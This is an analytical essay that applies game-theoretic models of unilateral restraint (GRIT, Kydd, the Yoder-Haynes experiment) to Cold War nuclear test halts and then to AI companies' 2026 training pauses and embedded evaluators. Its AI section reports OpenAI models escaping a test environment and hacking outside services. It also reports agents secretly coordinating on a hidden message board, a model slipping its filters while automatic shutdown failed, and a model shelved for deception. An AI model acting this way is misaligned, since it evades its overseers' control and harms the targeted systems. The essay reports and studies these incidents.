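Osgood wanted the first steps to be small enough that the initiator could survive a rival's bad faith. But an untrustworthy government can also take small steps at little risk. Making a step safer or easier to reverse usually raises b, so the rules that protect the initiator also make its early moves less convincing.

Kydd's solution is to find a first step of the right size. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of his model in which two governments choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and then choose again. If the stakes in the first round are too low relative to those in the second, untrustworthy governments cooperate in the first round so that they can cheat in the second. If the first-round stakes are too high, even trustworthy governments are afraid to cooperate.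 In between, only trustworthy governments cooperate, so they recognise each other.

The range that works follows from the payoffs above, with the 4 and the 3 swapped for an untrustworthy government. Suppose both governments start with trust t. If a government cooperates in the first round, a trustworthy rival will cooperate in the second, which gives the government 4 instead of 2. The expected gain from being believed is therefore 2t for both types. Compared with arming, cooperating in the first round loses a trustworthy government s(2 − 3t) on average and an untrustworthy one s(2 − t), because the untrustworthy one passes up a chance to exploit its rival. A step shows that a government is trustworthy if the gain of 2t covers a trustworthy government's loss but not an untrustworthy one's, so s must lie between 2t/(2 − t) and 2t/(2 − 3t).

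| Trust at the start | Smallest first step that convinces | Largest first step that a trustworthy government will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's claim that genuine security seekers can find a suitable signal however little they trust each other at first. The table supports his claim, but at a starting trust of 0.1 the first step has to be worth between about 11 and 12 percent of what is at stake later. No government can measure the value of a test halt that precisely, and its rival may value the halt differently. Sceptics call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that real governments often find a step that is neither too small to persuade a rival nor too dangerous to take.

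Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a Purdue University laboratory. A computer gave each player trustworthy or untrustworthy payoffs, paired the players at random, and told them the chance that their partner was trustworthy: one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and earned 50 cents if they correctly guessed whether the partner was trustworthy.

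Players were right to pay more attention to cooperation at high stakes. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating after a first round with middling stakes, as Kydd had predicted. But when the initial chance that a player was trustworthy was one-third, such pairs still failed to end up cooperating 60 to 80 percent of the time at those stakes. Low initial trust reduced cooperation far more than the theory predicted, even though Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. Governments have to estimate both the odds and the stakes themselves, which probably makes failure even more likely.

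### Repetition, inspection and larger steps

A defender of GRIT can reply that Osgood never expected one small step to be enough. If an untrustworthy government would take each step with probability 0.6 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.9, a rival who starts out 30% confident that the government is trustworthy would become 39%, 49%, 59% and 68% confident over four steps. The government could therefore raise the rival's confidence above two-thirds without ever taking a large risk.

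Repeated steps build trust only if each one is a new test of the initiator's intentions. An untrustworthy government that halted its tests for propaganda in August will probably renew the halt in January for the same reason. If it is as likely to renew as a trustworthy government, the receiver learns nothing from the renewal. Gorbachev announced his halt and then renewed it five times. Six independent steps of the kind described earlier would have raised trust from 0.3 to about 0.83, but Reagan's officials treated the announcement and renewals as one Soviet policy that they had already judged. Repetition is more informative when the initiator gives up more with each step, or takes the next step in a different field where the old motive doesn't apply. Osgood recommended both.

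Offering inspections can also make a small step more convincing. A government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, so it is less likely to imitate a halt that includes access to its test sites. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), a study of the 1987 missile treaty, argues that accepting verification is itself an act of trust, because it means accepting vulnerability to the other side. Khrushchev had refused to accept that vulnerability.

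Gorbachev offered to admit inspectors if the United States joined the halt, so he didn't have to admit any while Reagan refused. Letting American seismologists work in Kazakhstan was better evidence, because he did it while the United States was still testing. But their instruments could only show whether the Soviet Union was testing, and Reagan's officials mainly doubted its motives for stopping.

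Inspection also reduces how much trust the receiver needs. In the example, restraint against an arming rival is worth 0 to the receiver. If it can detect cheating quickly and resume its own programme, it loses much less, so suppose this outcome is worth 1.5. The trust it needs then falls from two-thirds to one-third, so even the weak halt, which raised trust from 0.3 to 0.39, is enough to change its decision.

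Osgood's other answer was to let the steps grow. The table of first steps supports this, since the right size rises with trust. Wheeler's objection about rising stakes, which Bidgood cites, also applies in the model. If the early steps are tiny compared with what an untrustworthy government could gain at the end, it will match every one and wait. The steps therefore have to grow soon enough that such a government would lose too much by matching them, which is riskier than Osgood's advice to keep them level until the rival responds.

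A government can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing an act that its rival cannot exploit. When Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, the United States gained no military advantage. But a Soviet leader who thought like his predecessors would have been reluctant to let the country's best-known dissident speak freely. George Shultz wrote in his memoirs that the release impressed even some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Domestic reforms of this kind can be large from the start, because their main risks do not depend on what the rival does next. They help only if the rival believes that a government's treatment of its citizens is a sign of how it will behave abroad, as American officials did.

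### The nuclear cases compared

The table below sets out the three best-known unilateral test halts and Bush's 1991 withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons. Bush's initiative did not cover testing, but it received the fastest and fullest response of the four.

| | Soviet halt, 1958 | American atmospheric halt, 1963 | Soviet halt, 1985–87 | American withdrawals, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the initiator | Low, after a large series of tests | Low, with no atmospheric tests due | Low at first, then rising as American tests went on | Mostly low, but hard to undo once warheads were destroyed |
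| Stage of the two weapons programmes | Soviet series finished, American series about to begin | Both had finished a series in the atmosphere | Soviet programme slowing, American build-up under way | Both largely finished |
| Means of checking | From abroad for tests in the air, disputed for underground tests | From abroad | Distant seismometers, then American instruments in Kazakhstan | No inspections |
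| Private notice | None: Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower four days later | None known for the halt, but private letters had arranged talks | One day, after a private suggestion seven weeks earlier | A briefing and a telephone call on the same day |
| Domestic pressure on the receiver | Alarm about fallout | Little from the public, but a quarrel with China | Strong in the House of Representatives | An economic crisis |
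| Response | A Western halt after seven months | Small steps within days and a treaty within two months | No halt | Similar cuts within eight days |

The stage that the weapons programmes had reached fits the pattern of rivals' responses best. In 1963 and 1991 neither side had much testing to interrupt, and the rival reciprocated. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of a build-up and refused to follow. The 1958 halt also fits, because the Western governments stopped only after they had carried out their own tests.

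But a rival that has finished its own test programme loses little by stopping, and may be about to stop anyway. The conditions that make a rival likely to follow a halt therefore also make it harder to tell whether it stopped because of that halt. This doubt applies to the Soviet Union in 1991, when it was short of money, and in June 1963, when it had no known plans for atmospheric tests.

The ability to verify a halt explains less than the theory suggests. The 1991 pledges were the hardest of the four to verify, yet the Soviet Union answered them most fully. American instruments were near the Soviet test site for the last months of Gorbachev's halt, but the United States did not stop testing. Verification mattered a great deal in 1963, when the two sides could agree on a treaty only after leaving out the tests that needed inspectors. It probably matters most when the rival wants mutual restraint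 but fears secret cheating.

### The conditions Bidgood and Revill propose

For governments that want a rival to reciprocate, Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, choosing measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and building on recent successes in arms control. They also advise raising the idea privately before announcing it, to rebuild trust. They present these recommendations as hypotheses because they examined only three cases: Gorbachev's test halt, Bush's initiatives, and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

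The table shows good support for the advice on timing. Bidgood and Revill conclude from that advice that a nuclear initiative is less likely to succeed now, while the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them, than it will be once those programmes level off.

Their advice on how much to give up has less support. Most of what Bush gave up in 1991 was of little use to him. Bidgood and Revill point out that the Gulf War had just demonstrated American precision weapons, which may have made short-range nuclear ones seem less necessary. But his measures were harder to reverse than a test halt, because a destroyed warhead takes a long time to replace. All three test halts in the table were easy to reverse, yet they met with very different responses, so reversibility alone did not decide the outcome in these cases.

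Private notice may not explain why Bush succeeded where Gorbachev had failed, though it is often given as the reason. Bidgood and Revill are cautious about this explanation because Bush's personal style, his good relations with Gorbachev and the size of his offer could each explain the result. Bush also gave less warning than Gorbachev had, hours instead of a day, but he asked for Gorbachev's reaction by telephone. A conversation may reassure a rival more than a letter, but a single comparison between two very different years cannot establish this.

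The recommendation to build on earlier agreements was met in 1991 but not in 1985. The two countries had signed START two months before Bush spoke, and in May 1991 they had finished destroying the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty. They had also jointly called for an international halt to arms supplies to Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In 1985, nuclear talks had only just resumed after breaking down. Kennedy's halt is an exception because it followed years of failed negotiation on the same subject, although the hot line agreement was nearly settled.

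All this advice reflects Bidgood and Revill's conclusion that a rival can read a unilateral signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. Yoder and Haynes found something similar in the laboratory, and Kydd's model shows why. This casts doubt on whether GRIT can serve its original purpose, since Osgood designed it for rivals who trusted each other too little to negotiate.

The biological weapons case shows that a favourable response can be misleading. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, after advisers told him that they were slow, unreliable and of little use in battle. He kept his chemical weapons, which his officials valued more. His administration seems to have given Moscow no private notice. The United States began publicly destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to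 a converted laboratory. By then Soviet diplomats had come to accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972.

On paper, Nixon's step succeeded even though it gave up little, and Bidgood and Revill credit it with building momentum towards the treaty. But the treaty had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A Russian scholar later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances whatever proof the United States had given.

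### A cheap halt answered and a costlier one refused

*Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) summarises Kydd's study of American opinion of Gorbachev, which covered political leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials, from the liberal left to Reagan. Kydd found that the Soviet proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear testing and stop deploying intermediate-range missiles required little sacrifice or risk and barely changed American beliefs. Opinion shifted with later acts, such as the Soviet agreement to destroy all intermediate-range missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the unilateral troop cuts and the acceptance of the revolutions in Eastern Europe.

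This describes August 1985 reasonably well, but it fits the following year less well, when Soviet generals and citizens were complaining about the halt and American tests continued. The reasoning can also become circular, because if a scholar decides how costly a signal was after learning whether it worked, costly signals will always seem to work. A fair test would measure what a government gave up without reference to the outcome, for example by counting the tests it had scheduled and then cancelled.

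Kydd's definition of cost offers a better explanation because it depends on whether an insincere government would have done the same. An untrustworthy Soviet Union could have had good reasons to halt its tests. If the United States had joined, the halt would have obstructed the Strategic Defense Initiative and a new generation of American warheads. If Washington had refused, Moscow could still have hoped to divide Congress from the president. The halt hurt the Soviet military, but it would have done so whether or not the government was trustworthy. Withdrawing tanks and troops from Eastern Europe was different because it reduced the ability to attack, which an untrustworthy government would most have wanted to keep.

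This argument grew weaker as the American tests went on and a purely tactical halt brought Moscow fewer benefits. But even complete trust might not have persuaded Reagan to stop testing. Kydd's model is about a receiver who would want to stop if it trusted its rival. Reagan's position looked more like deadlock, in which no level of trust, t, makes the receiver stop, so a better signal has no effect.

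Walsh adds that the government receiving a signal rarely acts as one decision-maker. In some countries, two domestic actors, such as a president and a legislature, can each block a change of policy. They may disagree because one trusts the foreign rival less, or because one would lose more from the change. A steady run of costly signals should bring their beliefs about the rival closer together, but it will not change how much each would lose. Walsh uses this to explain why the United States readily cooperated with Gorbachev on political questions but gave little economic aid. Democrats in Congress were willing to give more, but President Bush was not, and he could block them.

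The test halts show the same division. In 1986 the House of Representatives was ready to respond to Gorbachev's halt but could not persuade the Senate or the president, whereas in 1992 Congress had enough votes to impose a halt on Bush.

Khrushchev was much easier to persuade in 1963. He already had reasons to want an agreement, and he risked little by matching a halt that he could check from abroad. In the model's terms, he needed little trust and may already have had nearly enough. Even a signal that sacrifices little can persuade a rival in that position, though the talks already arranged might have produced a treaty without it.

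The 1963 halt required little sacrifice and worked, while the 1985 halt required a lot and failed. This is weak evidence that other halts would follow the same pattern, because the rival governments differed in what they wanted, how much they had to lose, and what they already believed about the other side.

### How much a few cases can show

Four cases are too few to separate so many possible causes, and somebody who looked only at the table could easily find a meaningless pattern. If each of the five factors in the table took one of two values at random, regardless of whether the rival responded, the chance that at least one would match all four outcomes would be 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28 percent. The fit between weapons programmes and responses is more convincing than the table alone would make it, because it makes sense on other grounds and the documents from 1985 support it.

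The cases are not independent either. Reagan's advisers judged the 1985 halt partly by what Khrushchev had done in 1961, and American and Soviet leaders trusted each other in 1991 because of agreements they had reached since 1985. All four cases involve the same two rivals, so their lessons may not hold for competitors without such a history or for more than two competitors.

Writers on the subject have also chosen famous cases, which often became famous because something important followed. Bidgood and Revill's study ends with short essays by other specialists that cover several lesser-known initiatives. In February 2019, after the United States announced that it was leaving the 1987 missile treaty, Russia said it would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022,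 and Russia ended the pledge in August 2025. The United States and NATO had already accused Russia of breaking the treaty with one such missile, so they saw the pledge as one an untrustworthy government would gladly make. Dmitry Stefanovich argues in his essay that it still slowed the missile race in Europe somewhat, though he acknowledges the objection that Russia may have been unable to build the missiles sooner.

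The United States tried something similar in space in 2022, when it promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites and scatter debris in orbit. That December the United Nations General Assembly backed the idea, and 54 companies in 17 countries later endorsed it. Russia and China reacted negatively. Tong Zhao, another of the essayists, thinks they would have found the same proposal easier to accept from a country outside the rivalry. If he is right, a sensible step can be harder for rivals to accept because of who proposes it.

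India and Pakistan are a more encouraging and less discussed case. Each declared a moratorium after its tests of May 1998, and neither has tested since, despite repeated crises and the lack of a treaty or inspections. Both had just finished a series of tests, so the case supports the view that restraint spreads most easily when neither side has much left to interrupt. Yet Rabia Akhtar describes both countries as rapidly modernising their nuclear and conventional forces. In her view, steps like the moratoriums have mostly bought time and made some parts of the rivalry more predictable, but have not led to the wider agreements that Osgood hoped for.

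## The pauses AI companies announced in 2026 and how rivals responded

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each held back some of their own AI work before any rival had agreed to do the same. A company first pretrains a model on a very large body of data. It then trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. It then tests the model, uses it internally and eventually sells it. A company can pause any of these stages and continue the others, so it matters exactly what each company stopped.

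### OpenAI slows down in August

The first slowdown came after two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and hacked four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI staff later said that the company's AI agents had left notes for one another for months on a message board that nobody at the company knew about.

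On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, with no start date. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were also on hold until security improved. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued.

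OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company was also under commercial pressure, because investors were disappointed with its growth and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

OpenAI described its two-week pause in the past tense, so rivals had no chance to join it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools for coordinating their pace. Neither asked a specific rival to act.

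Anthropic did not pause. On 14 August it had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its published 186-page report. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic still argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the pause. Liu Xiaojie reported some of the resulting doubts in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business daily Yicai. Some internet users called the security work a black box, and one wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

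OpenAI had other reasons to slow down besides its policy. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

### Amodei's essay and the promise to match it

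On 12 September, less than a month after Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies across the industry must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. Anthropic's own agents had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Amodei wanted every leading company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

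He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that the company had done so. He did not propose a halt. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei thought that without them, nobody could verify a promise to slow down. Gorbachev stopped testing first and let American seismologists into Kazakhstan almost a year later, whereas Anthropic started with the inspectors and had not yet promised to stop anything.

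This was an invitation, and Anthropic also called on governments to require other leading companies to match it. Altman replied within about a day. He agreed that pacing was needed, called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He added that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. He also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

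Other companies committed to less. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to the blogger Rod Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Neither company appears to have slowed its training in response. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies AI companies more than it competes with them. He said later that month that labs unable to control their systems should shut down.

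Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. Trent thought a slower frontier would protect Anthropic from competition. The 1958 moratorium had also favoured the leading side. But Anthropic had only promised embedded evaluators, which do not freeze anyone's position, so the objection applies better to Amodei's call for slower progress.

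The plan's second step raised a problem under competition law, because rival companies that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let them discuss safety. Constantin reported that the European Union had abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Altman's support for Amodei's call had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by late September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

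### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it offline. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

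OpenAI announced a second pause later that week. It covered training and evaluating the company's most capable models and running them with tools, which made it broader than the August pause. OpenAI would resume only after confirming that its fixes worked and finishing further tests against simulated attacks, and it set no date. It planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

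Days later, OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

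OpenAI presented both steps as repairs to its own systems and did not ask rivals to match them. Shelving a finished model costs a company sales. Outsiders can see that the product has not appeared, but they have to rely on the company's explanation of why.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

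The reported commitments concern oversight rather than speed. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump backed building more data centers on the same day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

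Under the accord, companies that had not volunteered to take Anthropic's first step agreed to a weaker version of it. According to Anthropic, the signers pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could presumably meet that pledge by having an auditor examine its records from time to time, without letting anyone work among its staff. On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year, Reuters reported.

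The United States and China had also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but it does not require either country to slow down. The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to the American companies' pauses, and no Chinese developer seems to have announced one of its own.

### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. On the 15th, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several other organisations. METR sent six people, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

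METR's researchers used their access to examine Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff. Although Anthropic was calling for slower progress, they estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say which important findings rested on redacted material.

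Unlike Khrushchev, Anthropic let inspectors in, but it controlled what they could publish. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but rivals such as OpenAI and Google have to rely on METR's judgement. They still get better evidence than an unsupported company statement, because METR can disclose that something is missing.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept its own promise. Altman said in September that he would share more soon, but as of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have named an outside team with employee-like access.

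### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic first announced a delay to its own training on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

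He also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as an experiment. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, but smaller-scale research continued.

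Amodei meant these steps partly as an example. He set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators at every leading company and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He presented Anthropic's measures as proof that the company believed in those principles. He did not offer to extend the delay if OpenAI or Google joined in, or threaten to end it if they refused.

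Amodei's theory of why rivals might follow differs from Osgood's because it does not require them to trust the company that acts first. In what he calls a race to the top, a company that adopts a responsible practice becomes more attractive to good staff, and competitors who want to hire the same people copy the practice to keep up. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

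This could work well for evaluators or published risk reports, which a company can adopt without slowing its training. It seems less likely to work for a delay, because a rival that copies it gives up part of what it is competing for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to get others to follow, so it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

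Outsiders had little way of checking the delay. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026) on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Eisenhower made a similar complaint about the Soviet halt of 1958. Another reader replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. METR's staff may be able to confirm the delay, but the organization does not seem to have published anything about it yet.

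The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81 billion, so the company was no longer trying to attract buyers for the offering. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

### How much time the steps buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a delay that set Anthropic back the full six weeks would halve its lead.

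The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its median estimate was only two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

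The gap exists mainly because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic's scientists find better training methods in December, the model they start training in January can use them, which makes up for some of the lost time. The delay therefore probably shortens Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks and gives the public less than six weeks of extra time.

The waiting period could matter more because it applies to each new frontier model. The table gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

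| Waiting period before a new model helps with capabilities research | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first row assumes that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The second row assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

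These figures measure only time. A company could use a six-week pause to fix a security hole it would otherwise have left open, and the fix could be valuable even if the pause delays the next dangerous capability by only three days. Lifland supports the steps but wants companies to go further and pause all AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

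Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They wrote that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future". They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, with the limits changing over time. They did not announce a new delay at OpenAI.

Pachocki offered a more specific version at about the same time. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

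perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. If it gives them one-half, its perplexity is 2. Better pretraining generally lowers the number, so a limit would set a level below which nobody may go for now.

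This kind of limit is attractive because it is a number that an outsider could measure. But Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies, don't show which dangerous things a model can do, and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English because it gives zero probability to words containing that letter. An auditor would catch that trick easily but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it ended. Pachocki did not say who would judge whether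 a company had complied. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party enforced it.

This offer is conditional, so it does not count as matching Anthropic's delay. But it gives Anthropic a definite proposal to accept or reject, which Amodei's announcement did not give OpenAI.

### Whether any rival has followed

The table shows how things stood on 5 December 2026.

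| Step | An invitation to rivals? | Cost to the company | Who could check | Restraint of the same kind from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Only a general call to coordinate | Two weeks of some training, a large run on hold, extra monitoring | Nobody outside | None at the time |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September | Yes | Some secrecy and staff time, but no delay to training | METR, with redactions | A promise from OpenAI, with no team named |
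| OpenAI's late September pause | No | Unknown, as OpenAI set no end date | Nobody outside | Anthropic's delay two months later, for other stated reasons |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Sales from an October release | Anyone, but not the reason | Anthropic's pause in general releases, for other stated reasons |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | By example, and as a case for legislation | At least six weeks on one model | Possibly METR | None yet |
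| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | By example, and as a case for legislation | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Possibly METR | None yet |

Altman's promise in September looks most like reciprocation. He made it within about a day of Anthropic's step, in the same form, and explicitly endorsed Amodei's idea. But OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and might have done something similar anyway. It was also only a promise, like a government announcing that it will stop nuclear testing without giving a date.

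OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, and Anthropic delayed its own training in November. Anthropic may have acted for its own reasons rather than in response to OpenAI. Amodei did not describe his delay as an answer to OpenAI, and in August Anthropic had argued against the need for a pause. The summer's incidents and the growing speed of AI research gave both companies a reason to slow down whatever the other did, much as the Cuban missile crisis gave both Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to seek an agreement.

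OpenAI's trouble may still have made Anthropic's decision easier. One LessWrong reader suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about being overtaken, because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn and Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, an ordinary technical failure at OpenAI would have had the same effect on Anthropic as deliberate restraint.

Rivals have had only five days to respond to Anthropic's November steps, so the lack of a response so far means little. The evaluators will provide an earlier test of Anthropic's influence, but the White House deadline makes that test harder to interpret. If OpenAI hires an outside auditor in December, it may only be keeping its word to the government. Giving evaluators free access to its offices, as Altman promised in September, would go further than the accord seems to require and would be better evidence that Anthropic's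 example had influenced OpenAI.

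## Whether the nuclear record applies to a single AI lab

Less than six months before Anthropic delayed its own training, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute, argued in Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* (4 June 2026) that a pause by one company would do little good. They warned that AI systems might become able to design and train their own successors, and they wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. But they thought a lab that stopped by itself would achieve much less than a joint pause, because its rivals would carry on and overtake it, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding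 the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

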